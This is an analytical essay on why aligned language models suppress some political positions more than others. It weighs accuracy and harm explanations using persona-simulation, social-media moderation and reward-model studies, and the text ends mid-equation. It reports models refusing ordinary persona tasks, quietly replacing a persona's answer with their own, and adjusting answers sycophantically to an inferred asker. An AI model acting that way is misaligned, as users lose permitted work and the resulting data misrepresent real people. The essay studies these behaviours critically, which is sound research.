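# Bias or Harm Avoidance: Explaining the Uneven Suppression of Political Positions in Aligned Language Models

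## What uneven sanitization is, and what calling it bias can mean

A language model shows asymmetric sanitization when it refuses to express, or waters down, the views of one political side more often than those of the other. The term applies to aligned models, which developers train to be helpful, honest and harmless after the initial training on large amounts of text. Sanitization covers anything such a model does to avoid expressing a position that someone asked it to express, from refusing outright to substituting a milder one without saying so. People disagree about what causes the unevenness and whether it is a fault.

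Uneven sanitization is a problem when someone asks a chatbot for a political essay, and a worse one when the model stands in for a person. Researchers now have models write the opinions of invented people and treat those opinions as evidence of what real people prefer. If a model states one side's views in full but softens the other's, the data misrepresent what people think, and models trained on the data can learn the error.

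### How a simulated opinion becomes data

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual second round of training. Developers first show the model prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Then the model produces four to nine answers to each prompt, human annotators rank them, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that ranks well. The annotators use both the developer's written rules and their own judgement. Later the developer may add instructions about politics, a classifier that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or a filter that alters the model's answers before they reach the user. Sanitization can enter at any of these points.

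A simulated user is a model instructed to answer as a described person, or persona, would. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas from US census records and gave them personality traits, core values and quirks. They took questions from an existing collection of people's conversations with chatbots, keeping the 3,868 prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4 judged likely to divide opinion. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing any persona, then read a persona's profile and rewrote its answer to fit that person's values. The dataset contains 317,200 pairs of answers, with the rewrite labeled as the one the persona prefers and the original as the one the persona rejects. Such model-written records of which answers people prefer are called synthetic preference data and are used to train or test other models.

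Nobody who actually holds these opinions takes part. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewrite 96 percent of the time, but it had also written both answers. Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people as a check and found substantial agreement, but those people were imitating the personas too. If GPT-4 softened a rewrite, the dataset would record it as the persona's true preference, and it isn't obvious that either check would catch this.

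Other pipelines divide the work differently. In *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), models write the personas and the questions, list several viewpoints on a question, and write an answer for each viewpoint. A model then labels which of two answers a given persona would prefer. The project generated more than a million preferences this way. It deliberately left out value-laden topics, and its ethics statement treats political use as an open concern. However, such data do get reused, as when *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses FSPO's personas and labels to train and test other methods.

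Labellers can only choose among the answers they are given, so a preference that none of those answers expresses will not show up in the data, whatever the reason for its absence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) put everyday prompts to 21 models and found that, in 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of the four answers in a set expressed traditional values, or none put economic and physical security first. Its survey of 15,000 people in five countries found many who prefer such answers. The models weren't refusing, and asking them for "diverse values" produced many of the missing answers.

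One remedy is to start from real people's survey answers. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) gave models the survey responses of 2,000 people in 20 countries and had them turn each person's responses into scenarios with a preferred and a dispreferred reply, about 500,000 in all. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the pipeline generates a reply that defends that view. Unlike with invented respondents, a researcher who suspects softening can compare the reply with what the person actually said.

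### The forms it takes

Suppose a model has to answer a question about what the government should do, in the voice of a retired welder who wants his country to halve immigration. It might refuse, saying "I can't write content that argues against immigrants." It might soften his view to "Maybe it's time to look at whether the current numbers are right." It might state his view but add a disclaimer that sounds like a press statement, as in "We should halve immigration, although newcomers contribute a great deal and deserve our respect." Or it might replace his view with "We need a fair system that welcomes people and keeps good order." The model could treat a persona who wants open borders in all the same ways.

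Real cases look much like this. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave models long life stories followed by survey questions, including one about cutting the number of polling stations in areas that favour the Democrats. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, refused to pick any of the four options, explaining that picking one would make it complicit. Another chat model picked "Never" and explained that it should stand by what was fair regardless of the persona's earlier answers. The second reply is arguably worse for a dataset because the substituted answer looks like the persona's own, while a refusal is visibly missing data.

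A model can also refuse when the question is not sensitive. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to play an accountant who helps clients evade taxes and to complete a questionnaire with items such as whether the world seems a safe place. It objected to the role in all 173 recorded attempts, yet it completed the same questionnaire under three other identities. The refusals were triggered by the persona, which was neither left-wing nor right-wing.

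Refusals also distort the sample of responses that remains. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes how selective refusal filters simulated samples differently across the conditions a researcher wants to compare. If a model refuses to voice the bluntest third of the welder's camp and the researcher drops the missing responses, the camp will look more moderate than it is.

Models can misrepresent people by exaggerating their views as well as by softening them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that simulated social-media discussions between aligned models often drift towards consensus, whereas real platforms are known for conflict. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), which simulated real participants in debates about the 2024 US election, found that giving the model more context about a user made its replies more consistent with that user's ideology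 but also more extreme.

### Two personas and three layers

Immigration is a convenient running example because surveys already ask about it with answers that cover the whole range of positions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) uses a question with four possible answers: let anyone come, let people come while there are jobs, set strict limits, or prohibit entry. In the example used here, one persona (the restrictionist) wants immigration cut sharply and another (the expansionist) wants it greatly expanded. An ordinary survey offers answers that fit both views. When people speak freely, however, they rarely stop at a survey option, and they tend to mix a policy preference with factual claims and, sometimes, hostile wording about a group. The statements below are invented.

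| Layer | Restrictionist | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Policy preference | "Cut visas by three quarters." | "Give a visa to anyone who applies." |
| Factual claim | "Immigrants commit most of the crime in this city." | "Immigration has never lowered anybody's wages." |
| Hostile wording | "They're parasites." | "The people who object are inbred trash." |

An accuracy criterion suppresses or corrects content because someone judges it false. It applies only to the middle row. A policy preference such as "Cut visas by three quarters" is neither true nor false. A harm criterion suppresses content because someone expects it to hurt people. It applies most directly to the bottom row, and may also apply to the crime claim if a developer thinks such claims invite abuse of immigrants. It applies to the policy preference only if the policy's effects count as harm. In that case both personas can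 cite harms, since the expansionist can point to people whom a visa cut would shut out, and the restrictionist to workers who might lose pay without the cut.

So a model that deletes "parasites" but keeps the visa cut complies with a harm rule, while one that changes "cut visas by three quarters" to "review visa numbers" goes further than either criterion requires, at least on a narrow reading of harm.

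The layers sometimes overlap. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) uses survey data that keep anti-immigrant prejudice and immigration policy in separate indexes. Yet the prejudice index includes the statement that undocumented immigrants are more likely than others to commit further crimes, which is at least partly a checkable claim. Word choice also matters, even when nobody is being hostile. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) swaps politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", while keeping the underlying question fixed. The swap reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. A test of how a model treats a policy preference therefore has to hold both the vocabulary and the factual claims constant.

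### Four things "bias" can mean

Someone who calls the unevenness biased may mean that people at the company intended one side to come off worse. A model's output is poor evidence of such motives. Timoneda distinguishes guardrails that developers impose on purpose from behaviour that emerges in training, and notes that developers disclose only part of the process, so an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a given behaviour.

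The charge of bias may instead mean that the model treats two positions differently although they are equal by the rule's own criterion. The natural test is a matched pair of requests that are alike in task, wording and severity and differ only in political side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, uses roughly this notion of bias. It points out that someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if he dislikes all animals equally. In the paper's lead example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes a sweeping critique of Christianity but declines to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, and offers criticism of particular doctrines and movements instead. Either reply might seem acceptable on its own, and the difference shows only when one reads them together. Even then, a defender could say that the pair is badly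 matched, because an attack on a minority religion may do more damage.

GPT-5.5 scores 38.0 percent for even-handed rhetoric, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the existing models, scores 47.4 percent. Neither this score nor its companion shows which side a model favors. The first reflects how far paired replies diverge. The second averages how helpful each reply is by itself, so a model that is equally evasive with the left and the right scores badly on it.

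Unequal result is a different complaint: one side's positions disappear more often overall, whatever the cause. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen without unequal treatment. Let *h* be the share of a persona's statements that contain hostile wording, *a* the rate at which the model suppresses those statements, and *b* the rate at which it suppresses the others. The overall rate is

*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

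In a hypothetical case, 30 percent of restrictionist statements and 10 percent of expansionist ones contain hostile wording, and the model suppresses 90 percent of hostile statements from either side and nothing else. The restrictionist then loses 27 percent of statements and the expansionist 9 percent. If the model also softens a tenth of the restrictionist's clean statements, that side's total rises to 34 percent. Of the resulting 25-point gap, 18 points come from what the personas said and 7 from how the model treated them. Equal totals can also hide unequal treatment. If the model suppressed only 30 percent of hostile restrictionist statements but still 90 percent of hostile expansionist ones, both sides would lose 9 percent, and the expansionist would have good grounds for complaint. How much hostile wording each side actually uses must be measured.

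In the remaining sense, the bias is in the criterion itself, and a developer can apply a rule consistently even when the rule favors one side. If "harm" includes denying someone entry to a country, every policy that restricts immigration is harmful by definition, while policies that expand it are not. Matched pairs won't reveal this bias because the rule doesn't treat the two policies as equally harmful. Timoneda argues more generally that whoever writes such rules has to decide which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve consideration. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and attributes the left lean to the objectives of alignment.

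Agarwal and colleagues may have encountered this in practice. Training on their survey-based data moved models closer to national value profiles on most dimensions, but hardly at all on gender egalitarianism. They suggest interference from existing safety norms as one plausible explanation, and leave open whether a closer match would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

### Cause, justification and direction

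Why sanitization is uneven and whether the unevenness is acceptable are separate questions. A developer may be right to deliberately suppress praise for a violent movement, even knowing that the rule will affect more people on one political side. A skew that comes unintentionally from annotators' preferences may still be indefensible in a model that is supposed to simulate a population.

Even a clear measurement can leave the cause in dispute. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' answers shifted right by 0.060 to 0.092 on its scale when the asker seemed conservative, but left by only 0.003 to 0.017 when the asker seemed progressive. The answers may have started so near the left end that they had little room to move further, or training may have given the models an ideology of their own. The paper argues against the second explanation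 because a firmly left-leaning model ought to respond less to a conservative asker, not more. If that is correct, one would still have to decide whether a starting point near the left end is acceptable.

There are three positions on asymmetric sanitization. The first is that it is illegitimate bias, because models suppress acceptable opinions from one side but allow comparable ones from the other. The second is that it is a side effect of reasonable harm and accuracy rules, which affect one side more because that side more often says what the rules forbid. The third is that the definition of harm already contains value judgements on which left and right differ, so even a consistent rule favours one side. These positions can be compatible, since the second could be right about "parasites" and the first about the visa cut.

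None of them settles which side loses more, or by how much. Here, "left-coded" and "right-coded" mean only that a position is held mainly by people on that side in the country under study. The political side of the speaker and that of the subject can have opposite effects on refusals. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), models refused far more often to write as a right-wing persona than as a left-wing one, but they also refused more often when the content concerned a Labour British MP than a Conservative one.

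Refusal rates also depend on who is asking. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) had users state their politics before making a request, so the persona here describes the user, not a role for the model to play. ChatGPT refused conservative-leaning requests 44 percent of the time for conservatives and 76 percent for liberals. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68 percent of the time for conservatives and 40 percent for liberals. With the two groups of users weighted equally, it refused 60 percent of conservative-leaning requests and 54 percent of liberal-leaning ones, a gap of six points. The gap between users whose politics match the request and users whose politics don't is larger, at around 30 points. Some of the variation may be noise, since *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found different refusal rates for personas that meant nearly the same thing. Even so,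 ideology was one of the categories where refusals varied more than among control personas in every model.

Those models are old, and newer ones don't share a single pattern. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position with any user, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time, though without adopting their view, and almost never answered anyone else. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had also accommodated liberals on abortion, so a lean measured in one release may not appear in the next.

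## Accuracy as a defence of unequal results

People who defend uneven suppression on grounds of accuracy start from the widely shared aim of limiting false information. Sixty-five percent of Americans want technology companies to restrict its spread, according to *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024). Few would openly ask for an exception for their own side. The defenders argue that if one side makes more false claims, applying the same standard of truth to both will suppress more of what that side says, even if nobody intends this and the standard doesn't mention politics.

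Suppose sides A and B each make 1,000 statements, and 40 of A's and 120 of B's are false. A checker that has no information about who made each statement catches 90 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 40 | 120 |
| False statements removed (90%) | 36 | 108 |
| True statements | 960 | 880 |
| True statements removed (5%) | 48 | 44 |
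| Total removed | 84 | 152 |

Side B loses nearly twice as many statements, although the checker has the same error rates for both sides. In general, if a share *p* of a side's *N* statements is false, and the checker removes a share *s* of false statements and a share *f* of true ones, that side loses *N*(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) statements. The gap between the sides is *N*(*s* − *f*) times the difference in *p*, which is 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.08 = 68 statements here. A better checker widens the gap, up to 80 statements for a perfect one, while a checker that flagged statements at random would produce no gap.

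Removing the same number of statements from each side would require the checker to treat the sides differently. To bring side B down to 84 removals without changing its 44 wrongful ones, the checker would have to catch only 40 of B's 120 false statements while still catching nine in ten of A's. Wrongful removals fall slightly more on side A, because it makes more true statements, and they account for more than half of A's removals.

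However, a biased checker can produce the same totals. If both sides made 40 false statements, and the checker wrongly flagged 5 percent of A's true statements but 12.1 percent of B's, it would again remove 84 of A's statements and 152 of B's. So the defence needs separate evidence of how often each side makes false statements, and that evidence should come from judges whom side B has some reason to trust.

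### Suspensions on Twitter

The best-known attempt to get such evidence is *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, which Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags in October 2020 about the US presidential election. They then randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

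The team then checked whether the two groups had behaved differently before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. Many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, so the team also had a politically balanced panel of 970 ordinary Republicans and Democrats rate news sites. By that panel's ratings, the median Trump poster shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden poster. The Trump group also shared far more of these links when the team counted only the Republicans' ratings, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. The panel doesn't seem to have marked outlets down just for being conservative, since it rated the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* relatively highly.

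The Republican-only ratings are the strongest part of the study because they answer the complaint that liberals decided what counted as misinformation. But the study can't show why Twitter suspended any account. One in the Trump group could have been suspended for automation or harassment. Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and content moderation* quotes the study as saying that political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension. That fits a neutral policy, but it also fits a neutral policy with some added bias, and Mosleh grants that the analysis doesn't rule bias out. The ratio of suspensions (4.4) is close to the ratio of low-quality links (4), but this proves little, because nothing in the study suggests that Twitter suspended people in proportion to their links.

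People who post election hashtags aren't typical voters either, and late 2020 was an unusual time. Reason points out that Trump supporters were more likely to share claims about a stolen election that year, and suspects that Democrats shared more dubious excuses after losing in 2016. Still, Mosleh's team found the same association in seven other datasets, which covered 2016 to 2023 and included data from 16 countries. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* also found it among users of each of seven platforms.

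Researchers disagree about why conservatives share more low-quality news. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* contrasts psychological explanations with explanations based on supply, citing a finding that more than 90 percent of articles from fake-news sites before the 2016 election were pro-Trump. A platform's rule can be even under either explanation, but the difference matters when applying the Twitter figures to a language model. If supply drives the difference in sharing, the figures will change when the supply does, and they don't justify treating the restrictionist persona as a likely source of falsehoods.

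### A crowd in place of experts

Rating websites is a crude way to measure truth, because a bad site can carry a true story and most posts contain no link. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, instead studied individual posts using Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes explaining why a post may be misleading. Other users rate each note, and the algorithm publishes it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. No expert defines "misleading", and supporters of one party should find it hard to get a note published on their own.

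Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 English-language notes on posts by people whose politics the researchers could infer. About 60 percent of the notes were on posts by Republicans. The crowd rated 10.4 percent of those helpful, compared with 6.8 percent of the notes on Democrats' posts. The program flagged 13,658 posts by Republicans and 5,911 by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The proposing and rating steps contribute about equally to that ratio, since Republicans attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful.

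The second step matters because partisans propose many notes that are never rated helpful. Of the 1,011 notes users proposed on Joe Biden's posts, only 13 were rated helpful. Renault and colleagues found more posts from Democrats than from Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts on X, so the imbalance isn't explained by Republicans posting more. If it arose because Democrats write most of the notes, the requirement for agreement across perspectives should have shrunk it between the first step and the second. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60 to 70 percent.

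The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The researchers inferred each person's politics mainly from the accounts that person followed, and the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when they used only one of their two methods. The imbalance also varies by subject. Republicans wrote 82 percent of the flagged posts about health but 64 percent of those about the economy, so a developer could not apply a single rate of falsehood to every conservative opinion.

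### Which claims get checked

Even a fair checker can judge only the claims people submit to it. Suppose sides A and B each make 120 false statements, but people submit all of B's and only a third of A's. The checker then catches 36 false statements from A and 108 from B, as in the table above, although the sides are equally truthful.

Professional fact-checking is open to this problem because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, collected 35,014 statements that the US organizations PolitiFact and Snopes had rated since 2008. The odds of mentioning a Democrat were 88 percent higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds of mentioning a Republican were 26.5 percent lower. These figures track who was mentioned in a statement, not who made it, so they don't show a reversal of the Twitter pattern.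 When Chuai and colleagues combined the mentions with a measure of anger, contempt and disgust, the false statements leaned in the Republicans' favour. Published checks don't include the claims that fact-checkers passed over, so we can't tell from them whether the checkers came across more falsehoods of this kind or went looking for them.

Fact-checkers have limited time, and Chuai and colleagues describe them as prioritising claims that seem harmful or urgent. So judgements about harm may already have shaped the figures that people cite as evidence about accuracy.

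Fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite figures showing that only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's give a verdict of "true" or "mostly true". Community Notes never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. To see what people doubt in practice, Wack and Warren collected posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify in early 2026. Grok judged 19,042 posts either true or false, and found 51.4 percent of these true. Only 3.3 percent of all the questioned posts carried a displayed community note. Published notes therefore probably cover a small part of what is false on X. The 2.3-to-1 ratio thus describes falsehood in general only if Community Notes misses about the same share of false posts on each side.

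Defenders can reply that scrutiny alone doesn't explain the results. More checks on one side will find more false posts, but they don't by themselves raise the *share* of checked posts that turn out to be false. If anything, heavier scrutiny should take in more of that side's ordinary, accurate posts and lower the share. In *@Grok Is This True?*, an analysis of about 1.7 million fact-checking requests from 2025, users from both parties were more likely to ask for checks on posts by Republicans. Grok and the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, were both more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. The higher success rate of notes on Republicans' posts also supports this reply. The reply is good but incomplete, because it fails if people submit only the most outrageous posts from one side and a broader mixture from the other.

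The same preprint casts doubt on the idea of a single standard of truth. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers had also rated, Grok's bot agreed with them 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 percent of the time. The assumption that a checker catches 90 percent of false statements and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones is therefore generous for contested posts, though not necessarily for simple ones.

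### Teaching a model to prefer true statements

Evidence about social media users shows what an even rule might do to people's posts, but not that accuracy explains the behaviour of a language model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to test that connection directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), using models that are now old. They studied reward models, which give an answer a numerical score. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between answers and then use its scores to train a chatbot, so any lean in the scores can pass into the chatbot.

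Fulay and colleagues first tested three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-wing statements than to right-wing ones. Those preferences mix helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, however, so the lean could have come from any of them. To isolate truthfulness, the team trained new reward models on four collections of true and false statements:

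- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out untruthful answers;
- FEVER, which contains facts about people, places and other entities, taken from Wikipedia;
- SciQ, which covers scientific knowledge;
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

The researchers searched the collections for political material before training, using keywords suggested by GPT-4 and reading the examples that matched. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of each of the other collections touched on politics. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples about climate change. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 examined 1,000 examples from each collection, also found very little. The researchers removed the political examples they found.

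The models came from the Pythia family, whose original training text is public, and had no previous training on human preferences. The team used three sizes, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained each to score a true statement higher than a false one. It trained five versions of each combination of size and collection, on different splits of the data.

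To measure political lean, the team had GPT-3.5 write TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. A reward model counts as left-leaning if it gives the left-leaning statements a higher average score. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the truth-trained models leaned left, and the larger ones usually leaned further left.

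The lean varied a good deal by topic. In the team's regression, a negative number means that the left-leaning statement scored higher. Adding each topic's coefficient to the baseline gives about −0.23 for labor unions, −0.10 for immigration and −0.07 for climate change in the truth-trained models. These models preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes (+0.03) and the death penalty (+0.15). The models trained on ordinary preferences leaned furthest left on climate change.

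Fulay and colleagues also considered whether wording could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a model could learn to penalize those words without learning anything about truth. So the team trained a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. It leaned similarly to the larger models on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, which suggests that wording mattered in that collection. The other three collections showed no clear relationship, and the team did not explain where the lean came from.

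### Whether that lean counts as accuracy

A defender of the accuracy explanation can point out that these models were given no instruction about politics. They learned to prefer true statements and developed a left-leaning bias, as we would expect if left-leaning statements fitted the facts better. This explanation would also support the claim in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that the lean follows from the aims of alignment.

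The results by topic fit the accuracy defence poorly. Accuracy should matter most on climate change, where the parties dispute established science, but the truth-trained models leaned left there only about as much as the baseline. They leaned left most on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about whose interests should count for more. They leaned right on the death penalty, and nothing in SciQ settles that question or the one about unions. Anyone who says the left lean on unions reflects truth has to explain why the right lean on the death penalty doesn't.

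The statement pairs are another weakness, since GPT-3.5 matched them by topic but not by severity. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one opposes same-sex marriage and adds that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model that penalised accusations would give the second statement a lower score regardless of what it had learned about truth. Gemma, a small Google model the team used to check the statements, gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal and the right-leaning ones 0.65 of being conservative, so the right-leaning statements were less clear examples of their side.

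*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which is about models that agree too readily with users, treats a systematic tilt in a reward as a trace of what the raters liked when the reward is meant to reflect people's preferences, but as a specification error when it is meant to track correctness. By that reasoning, the lean in the ordinary reward models could be a fair record of the people who rated the answers. The lean in the truth-trained models would be an error unless the preferred statements were truer, and many of them aren't the kind of statement that can be true or false.

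Later work makes some kind of learned shortcut more plausible. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reviews research that found reward models respond to surface features such as lists, bold text and emojis. The paper's own method for reducing such biases made the resulting chatbots more truthful on TruthfulQA in three of four settings. If formatting can affect a reward model's scores, political vocabulary could too. Using a reward model with a higher benchmark score may not solve this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares 27 models with scores from 47.8 to 95.0 on a standard benchmark and concludes that better models are not always less socially biased.

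Pretraining, a model's initial training on text, is the other likely source. Fulay and colleagues raised this possibility, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes the general claim in its title. The pretraining text may often pair scientific language with left-wing positions. Training the model to favour scientific statements could then also raise the scores it gives those positions, even if the facts don't support them. But the association would have to be hidden, because *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found total political bias of around zero in models that had only been pretrained.

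Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting guide, to compare models' answers with the positions of German parties, and found the strongest left lean in larger models. But *Only a Little to the Left* found that size had little effect among openly available models trained to follow instructions. Even a firm link between size and lean wouldn't settle whether accuracy explains the lean, since a larger model has learned more facts but is also better at picking up associations that have nothing to do with truth.

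Fulay and colleagues give good evidence that training on apparently neutral facts can shift a model's political preferences, but weak evidence that the shift makes the model more accurate. A convincing study would test the model on political claims with known answers, in equal numbers from each side, and find that it makes fewer mistakes as its lean grows.

### From false claims to policy preferences

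Even if the objections about selection and reward models all failed, and one side really did make three times as many false claims, the accuracy defence would justify removing those claims but not softening that side's policies. A policy preference, such as the restrictionist's preference for cutting visas, is neither true nor false.

A defender might fairly say that policies rest on facts. If the restrictionist wants fewer visas only because he wrongly believes that immigrants commit most of the city's crime, then once he is corrected he has no reason left to want them. But he may have other reasons, such as wages or a wish for slower cultural change, and people who agree on every crime statistic can still disagree about visas. A model can correct the statistic and leave the preference as it was. Most of the evidence in this debate doesn't separate factual claims from policy preferences,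 because website ratings cover neither and the TwinViews pairs mix both in a single score.

Refusals can also make it hard to tell whether a model is avoiding falsehood or harm. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, examined an automatic fact-checking system that searches for evidence using short passages about a claim written by Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the model to write supporting, refuting and balanced passages for each of 500 claims. It refused at least once on 94 claims (18.8 percent) when asked to support them, and on 2 claims (0.4 percent) when asked to refute them. For example, it wouldn't support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

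Accuracy alone would have led the model to refuse far more often. The unmodified model judged about two thirds of the claims false, yet it evidently wrote supporting passages for many of them. One was an old internet hoax in which Sean Connery writes to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Llama supported it by citing Walter Isaacson's biography of Jobs, which it dated to 2008 instead of 2011. The model seems to refuse when a claim is both doubtful and sensitive. Bakke and Heggelund describe the refused claims in one place as ones the model believes false and in another as potentially harmful.

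This asymmetry is between supporting and refuting claims. Bakke and Heggelund didn't sort the claims by political side, so their figures don't show whether either side lost more. A political gap would follow if one side's claims were more often both doubtful and sensitive, as the Community Notes figures on health suggest may be the case for Republican claims. The refusals did little damage in the fact-checking system because later stages compensated for them, and the verdicts moved by at most four percentage points. Simulating a user involves no such later stages, so if the model won't write the persona's answer, the dataset lacks that answer, even when it would have accurately reported a false belief.

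## Harm avoidance as a defence of unequal results

Harm avoidance might justify softening "Cut visas by three quarters" where accuracy can't, since someone can argue that the policy would hurt people. Defenders of uneven suppression appeal to harm in two ways. The modest defence is that rules against hate, harassment and incitement are neutral, and one side breaks them more often. The strong defence is that the rules favour the left, and rightly so. Nobody can consistently defend the same rule in both ways, because a rule can't be neutral and also favour the left.

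### What two developers' rules forbid

Several rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* restrict what people may do with Claude without mentioning a party or an ideology. People may not use it to promote violent extremism, terrorism or "hateful behavior", or violence or intimidation against people, animals or property. They also may not promote discrimination based on protected attributes such as race, religion, national origin, gender or disability. A separate section forbids them to humiliate or harass individuals or celebrate their suffering.

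thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post about the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, lists prohibitions on abuse, hateful content directed at protected groups, and contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence. Libertarian Guide's *OpenAI* quotes the extremism rule, which lets a model discuss such an agenda critically or factually but not praise it, and objects that the Model Spec is "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". That is true, since the rule allows condemnation and forbids praise. But the rule applies to violent movements of the left and right alike, and the modest defence needs only that kind of neutrality.

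The rules on hateful content are harder to call neutral. Anthropic's list includes national origin, which covers a restrictionist's insult that immigrants are "parasites". It doesn't mention political opinion, the basis of an expansionist's insult that opponents of immigration are "inbred trash". Anthropic's harassment rule might still apply to the second insult, although it refers to individuals, and OpenAI's rule on hateful content covers only protected groups. A developer who followed these texts closely could therefore suppress the first insult more reliably than the second. One possible defence is that people choose their politics and should expect rough criticism for it. Anyone who makes this defence is arguing for protecting some targets more than others, and should say so openly.

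Small changes in wording also matter. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed "nationality" where the current one has "national origin". Read literally, a ban on promoting discrimination by nationality would cover most arguments for immigration control, because visa rules treat people differently according to their citizenship. Anthropic presumably never intended that. Under the earlier version, users also could not "depict support for" extremist organisations, while the current one forbids the much narrower "material support". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes another old restriction, a broad prohibition on lobbying and campaign content of all types, which the company decided to revisit. That prohibition was even-handed in a crude way, because it applied to every side's campaigns.

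Written rules are also only indirect evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that training can teach behaviour inconsistent with it. So the modest defence has to show that the statements a model suppressed actually broke the rule.

Communications of the ACM reports a looser version of the defence from the researcher Rettenberger, whose team found that models' answers matched left-wing German parties best. He said he had expected this because developers usually train models to be as uncontroversial as possible, and right-leaning views are often more contentious. This may well be part of the cause, but it is a weak justification because a controversy has two sides. Giving a visa to anyone who applies is also controversial, and a model that avoided controversy consistently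 would soften that position too.

### A neutral rule with an unequal outcome

In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) use a mathematical model of a social media platform to show how a neutral rule can leave one side worse off even when that side is no more abusive than the other. Users in the model belong to a majority or a minority ideology, and some on each side are "toxic". Each user can write one post, and any post by a toxic user is toxic. The platform removes a share of toxic posts without regard to ideology.

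A reader's reaction to a post is

*U* = −*αD* − (1 − *α*)*T* + *ε*.

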